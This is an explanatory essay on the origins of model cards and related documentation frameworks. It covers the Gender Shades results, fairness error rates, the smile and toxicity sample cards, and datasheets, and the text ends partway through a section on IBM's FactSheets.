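# From the 2019 Model Card Proposal to Frontier AI System Cards

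## Why trained models needed documentation

A model card is a document that accompanies a trained machine-learning model and states what the model is, what it is for and how well it performs. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed it as a record of one to two pages, with test results broken down by groups of people. A related proposal, the datasheet, describes the data that go into a model. The companies that build the most capable AI systems have since adopted the idea and changed it considerably. They publish system cards, which are long reports on a deployed product that cover the model, its safeguards, the tests and the decision to release it. Much of the space in these reports is devoted to whether the system could help someone cause severe harm. Whether reporting on danger pushed out reporting on fairness depends on what the early templates called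 for and what developers wrote in them, and the change of emphasis alone does not establish it.

### How developers test a trained model

A trained model gets its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer, as in a conventional program. A training procedure uses many examples to adjust a large set of numbers inside the model until its outputs mostly match the right answers. Mitchell and colleagues documented two models as illustrations, one of which classifies whether a face in a photograph is smiling. Its developers wrote no description of what a smile looks like; they took a neural network that could already recognise faces and trained it further on CelebA, a public collection of labelled celebrity photographs.

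Since there is no written rule to inspect, developers test the model. They set part of the data aside before training, run the finished model on this held-out part and count the mistakes. They don't rely on the training examples because a model can do very well on those just by fitting their quirks. A held-out score estimates performance on new cases, but only on those that resemble the test set. The smile detector's test photographs came from the same collection as its training photographs, so the results are a better guide to its performance on pictures of celebrities than on passport photographs, for example. A benchmark is a test that many developers run with the same test set and scoring rule, which lets them compare models.

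The usual result is a single average, and an average weights each group by its share of the test set:

overall error = (share of group 1 × error for group 1) + (share of group 2 × error for group 2) + …

If a model is wrong half the time for a group that makes up 5% of the test set, those errors add only 2.5 percentage points to the overall error rate. A developer who sees 97% accuracy cannot tell from that number alone whether the errors are spread evenly across groups or concentrated in a small one.

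*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) gave a clear example in Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of celebrity photographs that had been a standard benchmark for face recognition. Earlier researchers had estimated that the people in it were 77.5% male and 83.5% white. One well-known system had scored 97.35% on it, but its developers had published no breakdown of that score by race or gender.

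### The Gender Shades study

Joy Buolamwini, then at the MIT Media Lab, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, tested three commercial products that classified photographed faces as "male" or "female". Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ sold them as part of larger packages of face-analysis services. None of the companies documented how its classifier scored on existing gender benchmarks or what data it was trained on. Microsoft warned that its algorithms "may not always be 100% precise", and Face++ disclaimed any warranty of accuracy.

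Existing test sets contained too few darker-skinned women to show how the products treated them. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark intended to be geographically diverse, darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of the 500 people, or about 22. Buolamwini and Gebru built a new benchmark from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They picked these countries because women held a large share of the seats, and because skin colours in the African and Nordic countries lie towards opposite ends of the range. Three annotators, including the two researchers, labelled each portrait for perceived gender and for skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-point scale that dermatologists use. A surgical dermatologist gave the definitive skin-type labels. Types I to III counted as lighter and IV to VI as darker.

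"Gender Shades" tested the three products on the portraits in April and May 2017. The table gives each product's error rate, in percent, overall and for each combination of skin type and gender.

| Classifier | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

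The worst error rate on the full benchmark is IBM's 34.7% for darker-skinned women. (Other papers sometimes give slightly different numbers, such as the 33% in the first draft of the datasheet proposal.) The formula above shows how much the overall error rate depends on the mix of people tested. Microsoft's four group rates, weighted by the shares in the new benchmark, average to its overall 6.3%. On a test set with IJB-A's mix, the same four rates would average about 2.2%, roughly a third as high, even though the product would fail darker-skinned women just as often.

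Breaking the results down by one characteristic at a time would still have been misleading. Face++ had an error rate of 16.5% on darker faces and 4.7% on lighter ones, but nearly all of its errors on darker faces were on women. It classified darker-skinned men more accurately than any other group, yet a buyer who saw only the error rates by skin tone might have inferred that these men were at risk. This is why intersectional results, meaning results for people who share two or more characteristics, are needed.

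Buolamwini and Gebru also tested whether differences between the photographs could explain the results, since the European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose than the African ones. They looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and the range of skin types was wide, and found the same pattern. Microsoft's classifier misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women there and nobody else, while Face++ misclassified 36.0% of them, the highest error rate in the paper. The comparison groups are small, however. By the paper's percentages, only about 27 of the 437 South Africans were lighter-skinned women, so finding no errors among them is weak evidence that the true error rate is zero. The study also does not establish the cause. Darker skin may go together with facial shapes or styles of gender presentation that were rare in the training data,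 which the researchers could not access.

The paper's definition of its error rate also does not seem to match its figures. It defines the rate as one minus the "positive predictive value", which normally means the share of a classifier's "female" (or "male") verdicts that are correct. But the Microsoft and IBM figures appear to be the share of each group that the product got wrong, because they add up to the overall rate when weighted by group size, which should happen only if they were calculated that way. The mismatch does not affect the ranking of the groups or the conclusion, but it is a small example of why a published error rate needs a definition beside it.

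These results describe three products in the spring of 2017, tested on posed portraits with binary gender labels. The companies could have run the same test and published the same table themselves. Mitchell and colleagues, including Gebru, complained that developers had typically learned of such errors only after release, from the people affected, and that any documents that came with a model contained very little information about where it failed.

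### Practices borrowed from other industries

The reformers had precedents in mind, and the March 2018 draft of *Datasheets for Datasets*, by Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, gives the fullest account of them. The title comes from electronics, where manufacturers issue a datasheet with every component. A capacitor's datasheet lists its operating temperatures and how far its capacitance may differ from the nominal value, with a graph of how the capacitance falls over 1,000 hours. Datasheets can run from two pages for a resistor to more than fifty for a semiconductor. Gebru and colleagues thought the comparison apt because a component's maker may never learn the purpose of the larger machine it is built into, where a small flaw can spread in ways that are hard to trace. Much the same is true of a face classifier built into someone else's product.

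They thought the practice had taken hold partly because buyers could not choose a component without the information, and partly because a manufacturer that had not ruled out a use might have to pay when the component failed in it. The sheets also depended on shared test methods. The International Electrotechnical Commission, founded in 1906, had about 9,000 standards in force, including more than ten for resistors. Machine learning in 2018 had no comparable set of standard tests, so a model's documentation would have to describe the test as well as the result.

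The precedent for reporting results by group came from medicine. Drug trials had often left women out or not analysed their results separately, and Mitchell and colleagues noted that drugs tested only on men had led to overdosing in women. According to Gebru and colleagues, eight of the ten drugs that left the US market between 1997 and 2001 had caused more adverse effects in women. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration required companies to break down safety and efficacy data by sex, race and age. Even so, as late as 2013, most federally funded trials still did not report results by sex.

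Both proposals use crash-test dummies as an analogy. According to *Vehicle Safety* (2023), a report from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the dummy representing an average-sized man has been used in American frontal tests since 1986. The road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), added small female dummies later, partly because airbags were killing or injuring smaller people. In 2003 it found that smaller occupants were also more likely to be seriously injured in side impacts, and in 2009 it began to require a small female dummy in the driver's seat for one of the side tests.

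The gap in deaths has narrowed. In cars from model years 1960 to 1999, a woman in the front row was 19.9% more likely to die than a man in a similar crash. For model years 2015 to 2020, the estimate is 2.9%, with a margin of error that includes no difference. Better airbags and seat belts explain part of this change, and GAO credits information from dummies with encouraging such improvements. But more recent NHTSA research estimated that women's risk of a moderate or worse injury in frontal crashes was 46% higher than men's, and their risk of foot and ankle injury 128% higher. GAO had noted that the dummies in use lacked lower-leg sensors and that the female dummies did not reflect some physiological differences between the sexes. In November 2025, the U.S. Department of Transportation announced specifications for a dummy whose shape and response are modeled on female bodies (*Trump’s Transportation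 Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils Design*, 2025), but its use in official tests still depended on a final rule.

So a test can include a separate result for women and still miss what injures them, and any table of results by group could have a similar problem. The analogy is also weaker because a car that fails the federal crash standard cannot be sold in the United States, whereas the model card was a voluntary proposal that no regulator enforced. Gebru and colleagues expected that AI would probably need laws as well as good habits, at least where the stakes were high.

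### From single-task models to frontier systems

The 2018 proposals mostly addressed models like the gender classifier, which had one task and could be wrong in only a few ways. Discussing later documents requires a few more terms.

The model is the trained network. Customers use the system, which is the model plus the instructions, filters, tools and access rules that the developer puts around it. The difference already mattered in 2017. None of the three gender classification products gave customers the underlying probabilities. Buolamwini and Gebru inferred from this that each company had chosen a cut-off between "female" and "male". Moving such a cut-off changes who is misclassified without changing the model.

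A general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, is trained for no single task, and others adapt it to many uses. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability. General-purpose models are hard to document the old way. A tester can list every mistake that a classifier with two possible outputs can make, but nobody can list every use of a model that writes, translates and programs, or predict which groups of people each use will affect.

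Benchmarks cover some of this, and developers supplement them with red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system fail or cause harm. Much of that effort focuses on dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could enable severe harm, such as helping with biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks autonomously. Strong performance on these tests is a cause for concern, whereas the problem Gender Shades reported was poor performance.

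A capability threshold is a predefined level of dangerous capability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. A safety framework is the published policy that sets these thresholds and sets out what happens when a model reaches one. For example, a framework might require the company to restrict access and tighten security before releasing a model that could give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon.

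### A short chronology

- February 2018: Buolamwini and Gebru publish Gender Shades.
- March 2018: Gebru and colleagues circulate the first draft of the datasheet proposal.
- January 2019: Mitchell and colleagues present the model card, a template of nine sections, at a conference in Atlanta.
- March 2023: OpenAI publishes a system card for GPT-4, a general-purpose model.
- September 2023: Anthropic publishes a safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy.
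- August 2025: The European Union's AI Act begins to require documentation from providers of general-purpose models.
- Late 2026: Frontier developers publish long system cards, with much of the space given to dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

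## The 2019 model card, section by section

Each of the model card's nine sections has a few short prompts. Mitchell and colleagues wrote the template for seven kinds of reader, from developers comparing rival models to people affected by a model they never agreed to, who might use the card to seek a remedy. A few prompts come with a note on who needs the answer. For the others, one has to infer the likely reader from the purposes the paper gives for the whole card. The nine sections were a starting list that card writers could add to or adapt.

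### Model details and intended use

The Model Details section lists the model's developer, date, version and type, its training method and any fairness constraints, a paper to consult, a citation and a contact address. Any reader can use the developer's name to look for conflicts of interest, and the date to judge which techniques and data were available at the time. The version number lets users match a known bug to the right release. The type of model matters mostly to engineers, who know what assumptions come with a given design.

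Mitchell and colleagues wanted the Intended Use section to be quick to read for anyone deciding whether to adopt the model. The developer lists the main intended uses and users, then the out-of-scope uses, which it did not build or test the model for. Warning labels on food and toys partly inspired the out-of-scope list. One sample warning rules out texts shorter than 100 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and another directs people with colour photographs to a different model from the same group.

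Developers could define the intended use as broadly as they liked. If a model was built simply to label images, they could give that as its intended use. But a broad definition makes the rest of the card harder to write, because developers choose which groups to test and which errors to count based on the use.

### Factors and metrics

The Factors section covers whatever might change how well the model works. Mitchell and colleagues sorted these factors into three kinds, which are groups of people, instruments, and environments. For example, a face detector may do worse on some skin types, with some lenses, or in dim or humid conditions. The writer of the card lists the factors that could plausibly matter and those the developer actually tested, and explains any difference between the two lists. An engineer can see from the gap what to test before using the model, and a regulator can see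 what to ask about. The paper gives skin type as an example of a legitimate gap, because a test set with skin-type labels might not exist yet.

Testing by group also requires assigning people to groups. Mitchell and colleagues recommended labels people chose for themselves, or labels clearly marked as an observer's perception. Where neither was possible, they suggested using public figures whose identities were publicly known. They also wanted privacy and legal experts to help decide which characteristics a developer may infer.

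The Metrics section explains how the developer measured performance and why it chose those measures. If the model turns a score into a yes or no, the card gives the decision threshold, which is the cut-off between the two. Ideally, a digital card would have a slider for moving the threshold and seeing how the errors change. The section also reports how uncertain the measurements are. It is mainly for people who will build on the model, but it matters to other readers too, because a problem can show up in one measure but not in another. For classifiers, Mitchell and colleagues recommended reporting four error rates.

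### The four error rates

Suppose a classifier labels photographs as "smiling" or "not smiling". A false positive is a "smiling" label on a face that isn't smiling, and a false negative is a "not smiling" label on a face that is. The four rates compare these mistakes with different totals:

- The false positive rate is the share of non-smiling faces that the classifier labels "smiling".
- The false negative rate is the share of smiling faces that it labels "not smiling".
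- The false discovery rate is the share of "smiling" labels that are wrong.
- The false omission rate is the share of "not smiling" labels that are wrong.

The false positive and false negative rates are error rates among faces with the same true class, whereas the false discovery and false omission rates are error rates among faces given the same label, which is normally all that a user of the product sees. The two kinds of rate can differ greatly, as in these invented counts for two groups of people.

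| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Smiling | 500 | 200 |
| Not smiling | 500 | 800 |
| False positives | 30 | 48 |
| False negatives | 40 | 16 |
| Correct "smiling" labels | 460 | 184 |
| Correct "not smiling" labels | 470 | 752 |
| False positive rate | 30/500 = 6% | 48/800 = 6% |
| False negative rate | 40/500 = 8% | 16/200 = 8% |
| False discovery rate | 30/490 = 6.1% | 48/232 = 20.7% |
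| False omission rate | 40/510 = 7.8% | 16/768 = 2.1% |

The classifier has the same false positive and false negative rates for both groups. Its overall error rate is slightly lower for group B (6.4%) than for group A (7.0%). But about one in five of its "smiling" labels in group B is wrong, compared with about one in sixteen in group A.

The cause is the number of people smiling in each group. Alexandra Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) gives an equation that links the rates. Rearranged for this example, it reads:

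false discovery rate ÷ (1 − false discovery rate) = (share not smiling ÷ share smiling) × false positive rate ÷ (1 − false negative rate)

The left side is the number of wrong "smiling" labels for each correct one. The error rates on the right are the same for both groups, but the ratio of non-smiling to smiling faces is 1 in group A and 4 in group B. So group B gets four times as many wrong "smiling" labels per correct one as group A.

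Several common definitions of fairness require one or more of these rates to be equal across groups. Equality of odds requires equal false positive and false negative rates, and the invented classifier meets it. Someone who relies on its "smiling" labels could still reasonably call it unfair to group B, because group B's false discovery rate is higher. To lower that rate to group A's without changing the false negative rate, the developer would have to cut group B's false positives from 48 to 12. Group B's false positive rate would then be 1.5% against group A's 6%, which violates equality of odds. As long as the classifier makes mistakes and the groups smile at different rates, no adjustment can equalise all three rates.

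Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a tool used in the United States to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In her data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. At any cut-off where a "high risk" label is equally reliable for both groups, their false positive or false negative rates must therefore differ.

Which error rate matters most depends on how the model is used and whose interests are at stake. Mitchell and colleagues gave the example of surveillance, where operators may want few false negatives while the people being watched may want few false positives. They advised developers to list all four error rates and explain which ones they had prioritised.

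There is good reason to report more than one fairness measure. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) includes a demonstration in which the researchers equalized false positive rates for black and white defendants by degrading the risk scores for black defendants until they were barely better than random. A card that reported only those rates would have made the less accurate tool look fairer.

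### Data, results, ethics and caveats

In the Evaluation Data section, the writer names the test sets, explains why the developer chose them and describes any processing, such as dropping images that contain no faces. Mitchell and colleagues wanted some of the test sets to be public so that outsiders could run the tests themselves. They also wanted developers to test more than typical cases. For a model meant for a workplace where most people are alike, for example, they suggested one test set that matches the staff and another with people who might be harder for the model, such as children and the elderly.

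The Training Data section would ideally be as detailed as the Evaluation Data section, to help readers judge what biases the model may have picked up. If the developer cannot share that much detail, "Model Cards for Model Reporting" asks for at least some basic information, such as how the data are distributed across groups.

Quantitative Analyses contains the results, broken down by each factor separately (unitary results) and by combinations of factors (intersectional results). This section bears most directly on fairness, and it is as useful to policymakers and affected people as it is to engineers. To explain why unitary results aren't enough, Mitchell and colleagues described a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Emma Degraffenreid and others claimed that General Motors' hiring discriminated against Black women. The judges reasoned that it could not have, because the company hired many women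 as secretaries and many Black people for factory work, but those women were white and those Black workers were men.

The results should come with confidence intervals, which matter more as the groups get smaller. An error rate of 6% measured on 500 photographs has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. On 50 photographs, the margin is nearly 7 points, larger than the rate itself. A card with many intersectional groups may therefore provide little information about some of them unless the developer collects more data.

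Ethical Considerations covers sensitive data, decisions central to human life, such as those about health or safety, steps to reduce risk, possible harms and any especially fraught uses. The writer should identify who might be harmed, how likely the harms are and how serious they would be, or record that the developer considered these questions but could not answer them. The writer can also mention here any review by an outside board or testing with a particular community.

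The prompt about harms is broad enough to include a warning about deliberate misuse. But the template's tests measure how often a model fails, and no section calls for testing what a hostile user could do with a model that works well. The template also has no section for the release decision. Mitchell and colleagues expected the card to accompany a model after a careful review had found that its foreseeable benefits outweighed its foreseeable risks.

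The Caveats and Recommendations section covers anything the other sections leave out, including further tests worth running given the results, relevant groups missing from the test data, and the ideal test set. It is most useful to the next person who evaluates the model.

### The smile detector

The paper's first sample card describes a smile classifier trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Mitchell and colleagues intended it for adding cartoon smiles to pictures, describing photographs to blind people and finding smiling photos in an album. The card rules out detecting emotions because the labellers judged only whether a face appeared to be smiling, not how the person felt.

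The smiling classifier's card lists gender, age, race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity as relevant factors. The developers tested only gender and age, in two categories each, because no public smiling dataset had labels for the other factors. Although the team included a Gender Shades author, it could not report results by skin type. The card makes this omission easy to see by mentioning it in the caveats, which also refer to Gender Shades.

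All four error rates lie roughly between 4% and 14% at a decision threshold of 0.5. The card gives 95% confidence intervals, calculated by repeatedly resampling the test data. Mitchell and colleagues noted that the false discovery rate was much higher for older men than for the other groups, so an unusually large share of the "smiling" labels on their photographs were wrong. Men as a whole also had a higher false negative rate, so the model missed more of their real smiles. The researchers concluded that the model might not suit a diverse audience and might work best where detecting a smile matters more than detecting its absence.

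The high false discovery rate for older men may mean that the model too readily classifies them as smiling. But the rate would also be high if few of the older men in the photographs were smiling, as in group B of the invented example. Mitchell and colleagues did not discuss this second possibility. They suggested training the model further on images of older men, which better fits the first explanation. Readers can test which explanation is more likely because the card reports all four rates. If the false positive rate for older men is ordinary, the high false discovery rate probably comes from the mix of photographs.

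Such a reader's first obstacle would be the card's definitions. The sentence explaining the false discovery and false omission rates mixes up a face's true condition with the model's prediction, and a reader could easily mistake these rates for the false positive and false negative rates.

### The toxicity classifier

The second card describes the toxicity model in Perspective API, an online service that was already in use. The service comes from Jigsaw, a unit of Google's parent company Alphabet. The model scores how likely people are to perceive a comment as toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone want to leave a discussion. The card recommends using the model to help human moderators and to give people feedback as they write, but rules out fully automated moderation and judgements about specific individuals.

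Early versions of such models gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man", as Dixon, Li and colleagues reported in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017). Lucy Vasserman, who worked on both Perspective and the model card paper, showed in a slide presentation that a naively trained model gave the sentence "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" a score of 0.82 out of 1 (Vasserman, in *Conversation—AI*).

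Dixon and colleagues traced the problem to the training data, comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About a tenth of the comments in the held-out test set were toxic. If the training data had a similar rate, roughly half or more of the comments containing the word were toxic. The model had learned to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity. When the researchers added 4,620 presumably harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to balance the data, false positive rates became more even across identity terms, with almost no loss of overall performance. Adding the same number of random passages had no such benefit, so the improvement did not come merely from having more data.

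Many websites use the scores to sort comments rather than to delete them, so measuring the bias required a test that did not depend on a particular threshold. A standard choice is the AUC, or area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

Calculating the AUC separately for each group can miss bias against one of them. Dixon and colleagues imagined a model that gives inflated toxicity scores to every comment containing the word "short". Among those comments, the toxic ones still tend to score higher than the harmless ones, so the AUC is 0.93, the same as for comments containing "tall" or "average". But harmless comments containing "short" score higher than many toxic comments without the word.

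Pinned AUC is meant to detect this. The tester takes a sample of comments that mention the group, adds an equally large sample from the full test set and calculates the AUC on the mixture. In the imagined case, pinned AUC was 0.79 for "short" and 0.84 for the other two words.

The card reports pinned AUC for versions 1 and 5 of Perspective's toxicity model. The test comments came from templates filled with different identity terms, such as "I am a … person, ask me anything" (not toxic) and "I hate all …" (toxic). Mitchell and colleagues found that version 1 did poorly on several terms, especially "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual", and that version 5 performed more evenly across terms. They concluded that developers should update the card with every release, and thought that Jigsaw might have found some of the biases earlier if it had been writing cards from the start.

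*Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) reports scores for version 1 and the later version 6 on the same kind of template test. Pinned AUC rose from 0.87 to 0.96 for "gay", from 0.85 to 0.98 for "homosexual" and from 0.91 to 0.99 for "lesbian". For "heterosexual", it was already 0.98 in version 1.

That report, however, was mainly meant to warn people about the metric. It came out in March 2019, two months after the conference where Mitchell and colleagues presented the model card, and Vasserman also co-wrote it. The team removed half of the non-toxic comments containing "gay" from the test set and changed nothing else. Version 1's pinned AUC for the word rose from 0.87 to 0.91, so the same model looked less biased. Pinned AUC averages several comparisons between toxic and non-toxic comments, inside and outside the group, and the weight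 of each depends on how many comments of each kind the test set contains. The template test was half toxic for every term, so the problem does not undermine the results on the card. But real comments are rarely so balanced, and a developer who copied the metric from the sample card could easily have got misleading results.

*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), by the same team, proposed separate measures instead. One AUC compares toxic and non-toxic comments about the group. A second compares non-toxic comments about the group with toxic comments about others, and a low value suggests false positives. A third compares toxic comments about the group with non-toxic comments about others, and a low value suggests false negatives. A card then has more numbers to explain, but readers can tell which kind of mistake the model makes.

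The card's caveats include a warning that the artificial comments covered only a small set of very specific cases. The warning was justified, because according to Vasserman, version 6 was clearly better than version 1 on artificial comments but had mixed results on real ones. The bias had been worst in short comments, where it shrank but did not disappear.

The choice of factors left a more serious gap. The card gives results by the identities mentioned in comments, but not by who wrote them. According to VentureBeat, researchers at the University of Washington showed in 2019 that Perspective flagged Black users' tweets as offensive more often than those of white users. Perspective could have had excellent scores on every identity term and still shown this disparity. When Fortune (2019) asked Jigsaw about racial bias in Perspective, the company pointed to its model cards as part of its efforts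 to reduce bias. A card can help people notice a bias only if the developer has tested for it, and someone still has to fix the model. Jigsaw is retiring the service, which will run until 31 December 2026, according to the company's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

### The limits the authors conceded

Mitchell and colleagues explicitly left developers much discretion over what to disclose. They wrote that the Model Details section should not require anyone to reveal private information or proprietary training techniques, and that companies might disclose less than academic groups. They also accepted that training data could stay undisclosed if proprietary or covered by a non-disclosure agreement.

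The paper's own toxicity card shows what information readers can lose through this concession. Its training data section describes the data as proprietary, names Wikipedia and the New York Times as sources and explains how people labelled the comments. It does not give the distribution across groups, which the template treats as a minimum. Yet a figure of this kind, the share of toxic comments that contained the word "gay", had explained why such models failed. The smile detector's card also omits the distribution, though anyone can download CelebA and calculate it.

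*Model Cards for Model Reporting* also doubts that model cards could be standardised enough, at least in the near term, to prevent misleading reports, whether deliberate or accidental. The template leaves the developer to choose the factors, metrics and test data, and each choice can make a model look better than it is even if every reported number is accurate. Outsiders can check whether a section has been filled in more easily than they can judge its quality. When Bhat, Coursey and colleagues graded published cards for *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (2023), their raters often disagreed about how well a card described a model, so the team used yes-or-no questions about whether the information was there.

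Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on the integrity of whoever writes it. They therefore described the card as one tool among several, to be used alongside third-party audits, adversarial testing and better ways for users to report problems. Their own examples are a weak test of the writer's integrity. The smile detector was a demonstration by researchers, and the worst results on the toxicity card belonged to a version that Jigsaw had already replaced. Neither card shows what a company would publish about serious failures in a product it was still trying to sell.

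## Other documentation frameworks of 2018–2020

A model card describes one trained model, which leaves little room for the data behind the model or the product around it. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers, including some who had worked on the model card, proposed documents for both. Most of these proposals borrowed their form from another field, as *Data Statements* (McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman, 2024) describes in a comparison of six formats. One, for example, adapted the nutrition label on packaged food. According to the same paper, the model card was inspired by TRIPOD, a reporting guideline in medicine.

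### Data statements for language

In *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, Bender and Friedman (2018) proposed that a description accompany any collection of speech or writing used to build or test language software. Surveys of two conferences had found that 33% to 81% of papers did not name the language they studied, which always appeared to be English. Papers very rarely gave any detail about the people whose language had been collected, yet speech recognisers and other language tools tend to work better for people who resemble those in the training data.

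The researchers who create a dataset write a long-form data statement with nine parts, ideally while creating the dataset. They explain why they chose the texts and which variety of a language the texts contain, such as English as spoken in Palo Alto, California. They describe the age, gender, ethnicity, native language and socioeconomic status of the speakers and of the annotators, the people who labelled the data. The other parts cover the setting and intended audience, genre and topic, recording quality, any other relevant information, and the data statements of any older datasets included in the new one. Researchers who later use the dataset in a paper add a summary of 60 to 100 words and point to the long form. Bender and Friedman admitted that the summary might seem redundant for well-known datasets, but they wanted people to consider each time whether the data suited the task.

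One of their two sample statements describes a dataset of about 19,000 tweets labeled for hate speech. The dataset's creators searched Twitter for contentious terms, some suggested by members of feminist Facebook groups and some chosen by intuition, and also collected the timelines of certain prolific users of those terms. A developer who knows this can see that the tweets do not represent Twitter as a whole, and that a classifier trained on them might learn the habits of a few prolific users.

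Describing people in such detail can reveal who they are, especially in a small group. Bender and Friedman suggested giving ranges instead of exact values and asking speakers and annotators for permission to publish. For text gathered from the web, dataset creators may not know who the speakers were, but Bender and Friedman thought it was still useful to record that the information was unavailable.

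### The Dataset Nutrition Label

Writing a data statement requires someone who knows where the data came from. Holland, Hosny and colleagues (2018), in *The Dataset Nutrition Label*, focused more on people who have just obtained a dataset and must quickly decide whether to build a model with it. In their online survey, 74% of respondents said that their organisations had no explicit best practices for analysing data at this stage. The survey was small and mostly reached Americans and Europeans in the private sector.

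The label is an interactive web page made up of modules, of which the prototype had seven. Only the metadata module is compulsory. It holds basic facts such as the file's size, its licence and the share of missing entries. Whoever makes the label types in the source of the data and the meaning of each column. Software calculates simple statistics and charts how any two columns relate. Of the two most technical modules, one generates synthetic data, which helps with rare entries, and the other compares the dataset with an outside source such as the census. Anyone with the data can make a label, including people who had no part in collecting it.

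For the prototype, Holland and colleagues used a database of payments from drug and medical-device companies to American doctors and teaching hospitals. When they compared it with the 2010 census by postal code, they found a slight positive correlation between payments and the white share of the population. A developer who had planned to keep race out of a model would learn that the payment data still contained some information about it.

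Such a comparison reveals only the relationships someone thought to check, and the census may itself contain errors. The prototype also handled only tables of fewer than 10,000 rows, so it was no help with photographs or long texts. Holland and colleagues suggested that a label might stand in for a dataset a company wants to keep secret. Outsiders could then examine the data's main features without seeing the data, but the company would probably have to make the label itself, and outsiders could not independently check it.

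### Datasheets for datasets

Gebru and colleagues designed the datasheet for datasets of any kind. The creators fill it in, and they should read all the questions before they collect anything, then answer each group at the matching stage of the work. Apart from the creators themselves, the main readers are people deciding whether to use the dataset. The January 2020 version has seven groups of questions, and these are typical of each:

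- **Motivation:** Why did the creators make the dataset? On whose behalf, and who paid for it?
- **Composition:** What does each item represent? Does the dataset identify subgroups, and how large is each? Could a reader identify individual people?
- **Collection process:** Did the people in the data know about the collection and consent to it, and can they withdraw consent? Who did the collecting, and how much were they paid? What did it cost in money, computation and energy, and what was its estimated carbon footprint?
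- **Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling:** What did the creators change or remove? Did they keep the raw data?
- **Uses:** What have people used the dataset for already? Could anything about it lead to unfair treatment of a group? For which tasks should nobody use it?
- **Distribution:** Will the dataset go to outsiders, and under what licence? Do export controls apply?
- **Maintenance:** Who looks after the dataset? Is there a list of known errors? If the creators promised to delete people's data after a certain time, how will they do so?

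Several of these questions have no counterpart in the model card's template, notably those about consent, pay and energy.

Gebru and colleagues tried the questions on product teams at two large American technology companies and revised the design as a result. The teams tended to avoid questions about law and ethics when these had their own section, so Gebru and colleagues moved them to the relevant stages of the work. On the advice of outside lawyers, they also stopped asking whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked instead for facts that bear on compliance, so that nobody filling in a datasheet would have to make a legal judgement. The model card has a separate section for ethical considerations, which developers may be tempted to skip for the same reason.

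Unlike the nutrition label's makers, Gebru and colleagues did not want software to fill in the datasheet. They thought datasheets mainly helped dataset creators by making them reflect on their work while they could still change it, and that automation would take away this chance to reflect. They also worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. Their position is strongest for questions about consent or motive, since a program cannot find out whether someone agreed to be photographed. It is weaker for sizes, dates, group totals and counts of missing entries, where software would save time and might make fewer mistakes.

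### A completed datasheet

Gebru and colleagues wrote a datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a face-recognition benchmark whose subjects were mostly male and mostly white. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst had released it in 2007, with funding from the US National Science Foundation, so that others could test whether software could tell if two photographs showed the same person. Gebru and colleagues worked from published sources years later, and chose this dataset largely because its creators had documented it unusually well.

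The datasheet contains information that a user of the dataset could easily miss. The photographs came from news articles, and a program called the Viola-Jones detector found the faces in them. Gebru and colleagues pointed out that the detector might make systematic errors by race, gender or age, and that the dataset included few faces in profile because of it. Only 1.57% of the people were in the youngest age group, up to 20. The researchers warned against using the dataset for high-stakes tasks such as law enforcement.

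The datasheet records "unknown" for ethical review, the period of collection and whether the people in the photographs had been notified. Nobody had asked those people for consent. Crowd workers added the labels for age, race and gender, but the datasheet does not record their pay. It also omits the question about resource costs.

Some of the answers are also weak. One question asks about sensitive data, including race and biometric data. Gebru and colleagues answered that the dataset held nothing confidential because it all came from news stories. This doesn't answer the question, because a published photograph can still reveal someone's race or help a machine recognise them. They also judged the risk of harm to be minimal because the data were already public, which fits poorly with their own warning about law enforcement. The number of people is given as 5,749 in the text and 5,649 in a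 table. The text must be right, because the datasheet counts 1,680 people with several photographs and 4,069 with one. A reader can catch that error by adding two numbers, but only the people who made the dataset can supply the missing information about consent and pay.

### IBM's FactSheets

Businesses often buy AI as a finished service and never see the model or the data. According to a figure cited in *A Framework for Fostering Transparency in Shared Artificial Intelligence Models* (Barclay, Taylor and colleagues, 2020), outside providers had developed and implemented 24% of machine-learning uses in UK financial services. *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018), written at IBM, proposed a document covering the whole service. It argued that a single service may combine many models, and that safe components can make an unsafe system. Suppliers would fill in the FactSheet for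 their customers, who are often software developers without much expertise in machine learning.

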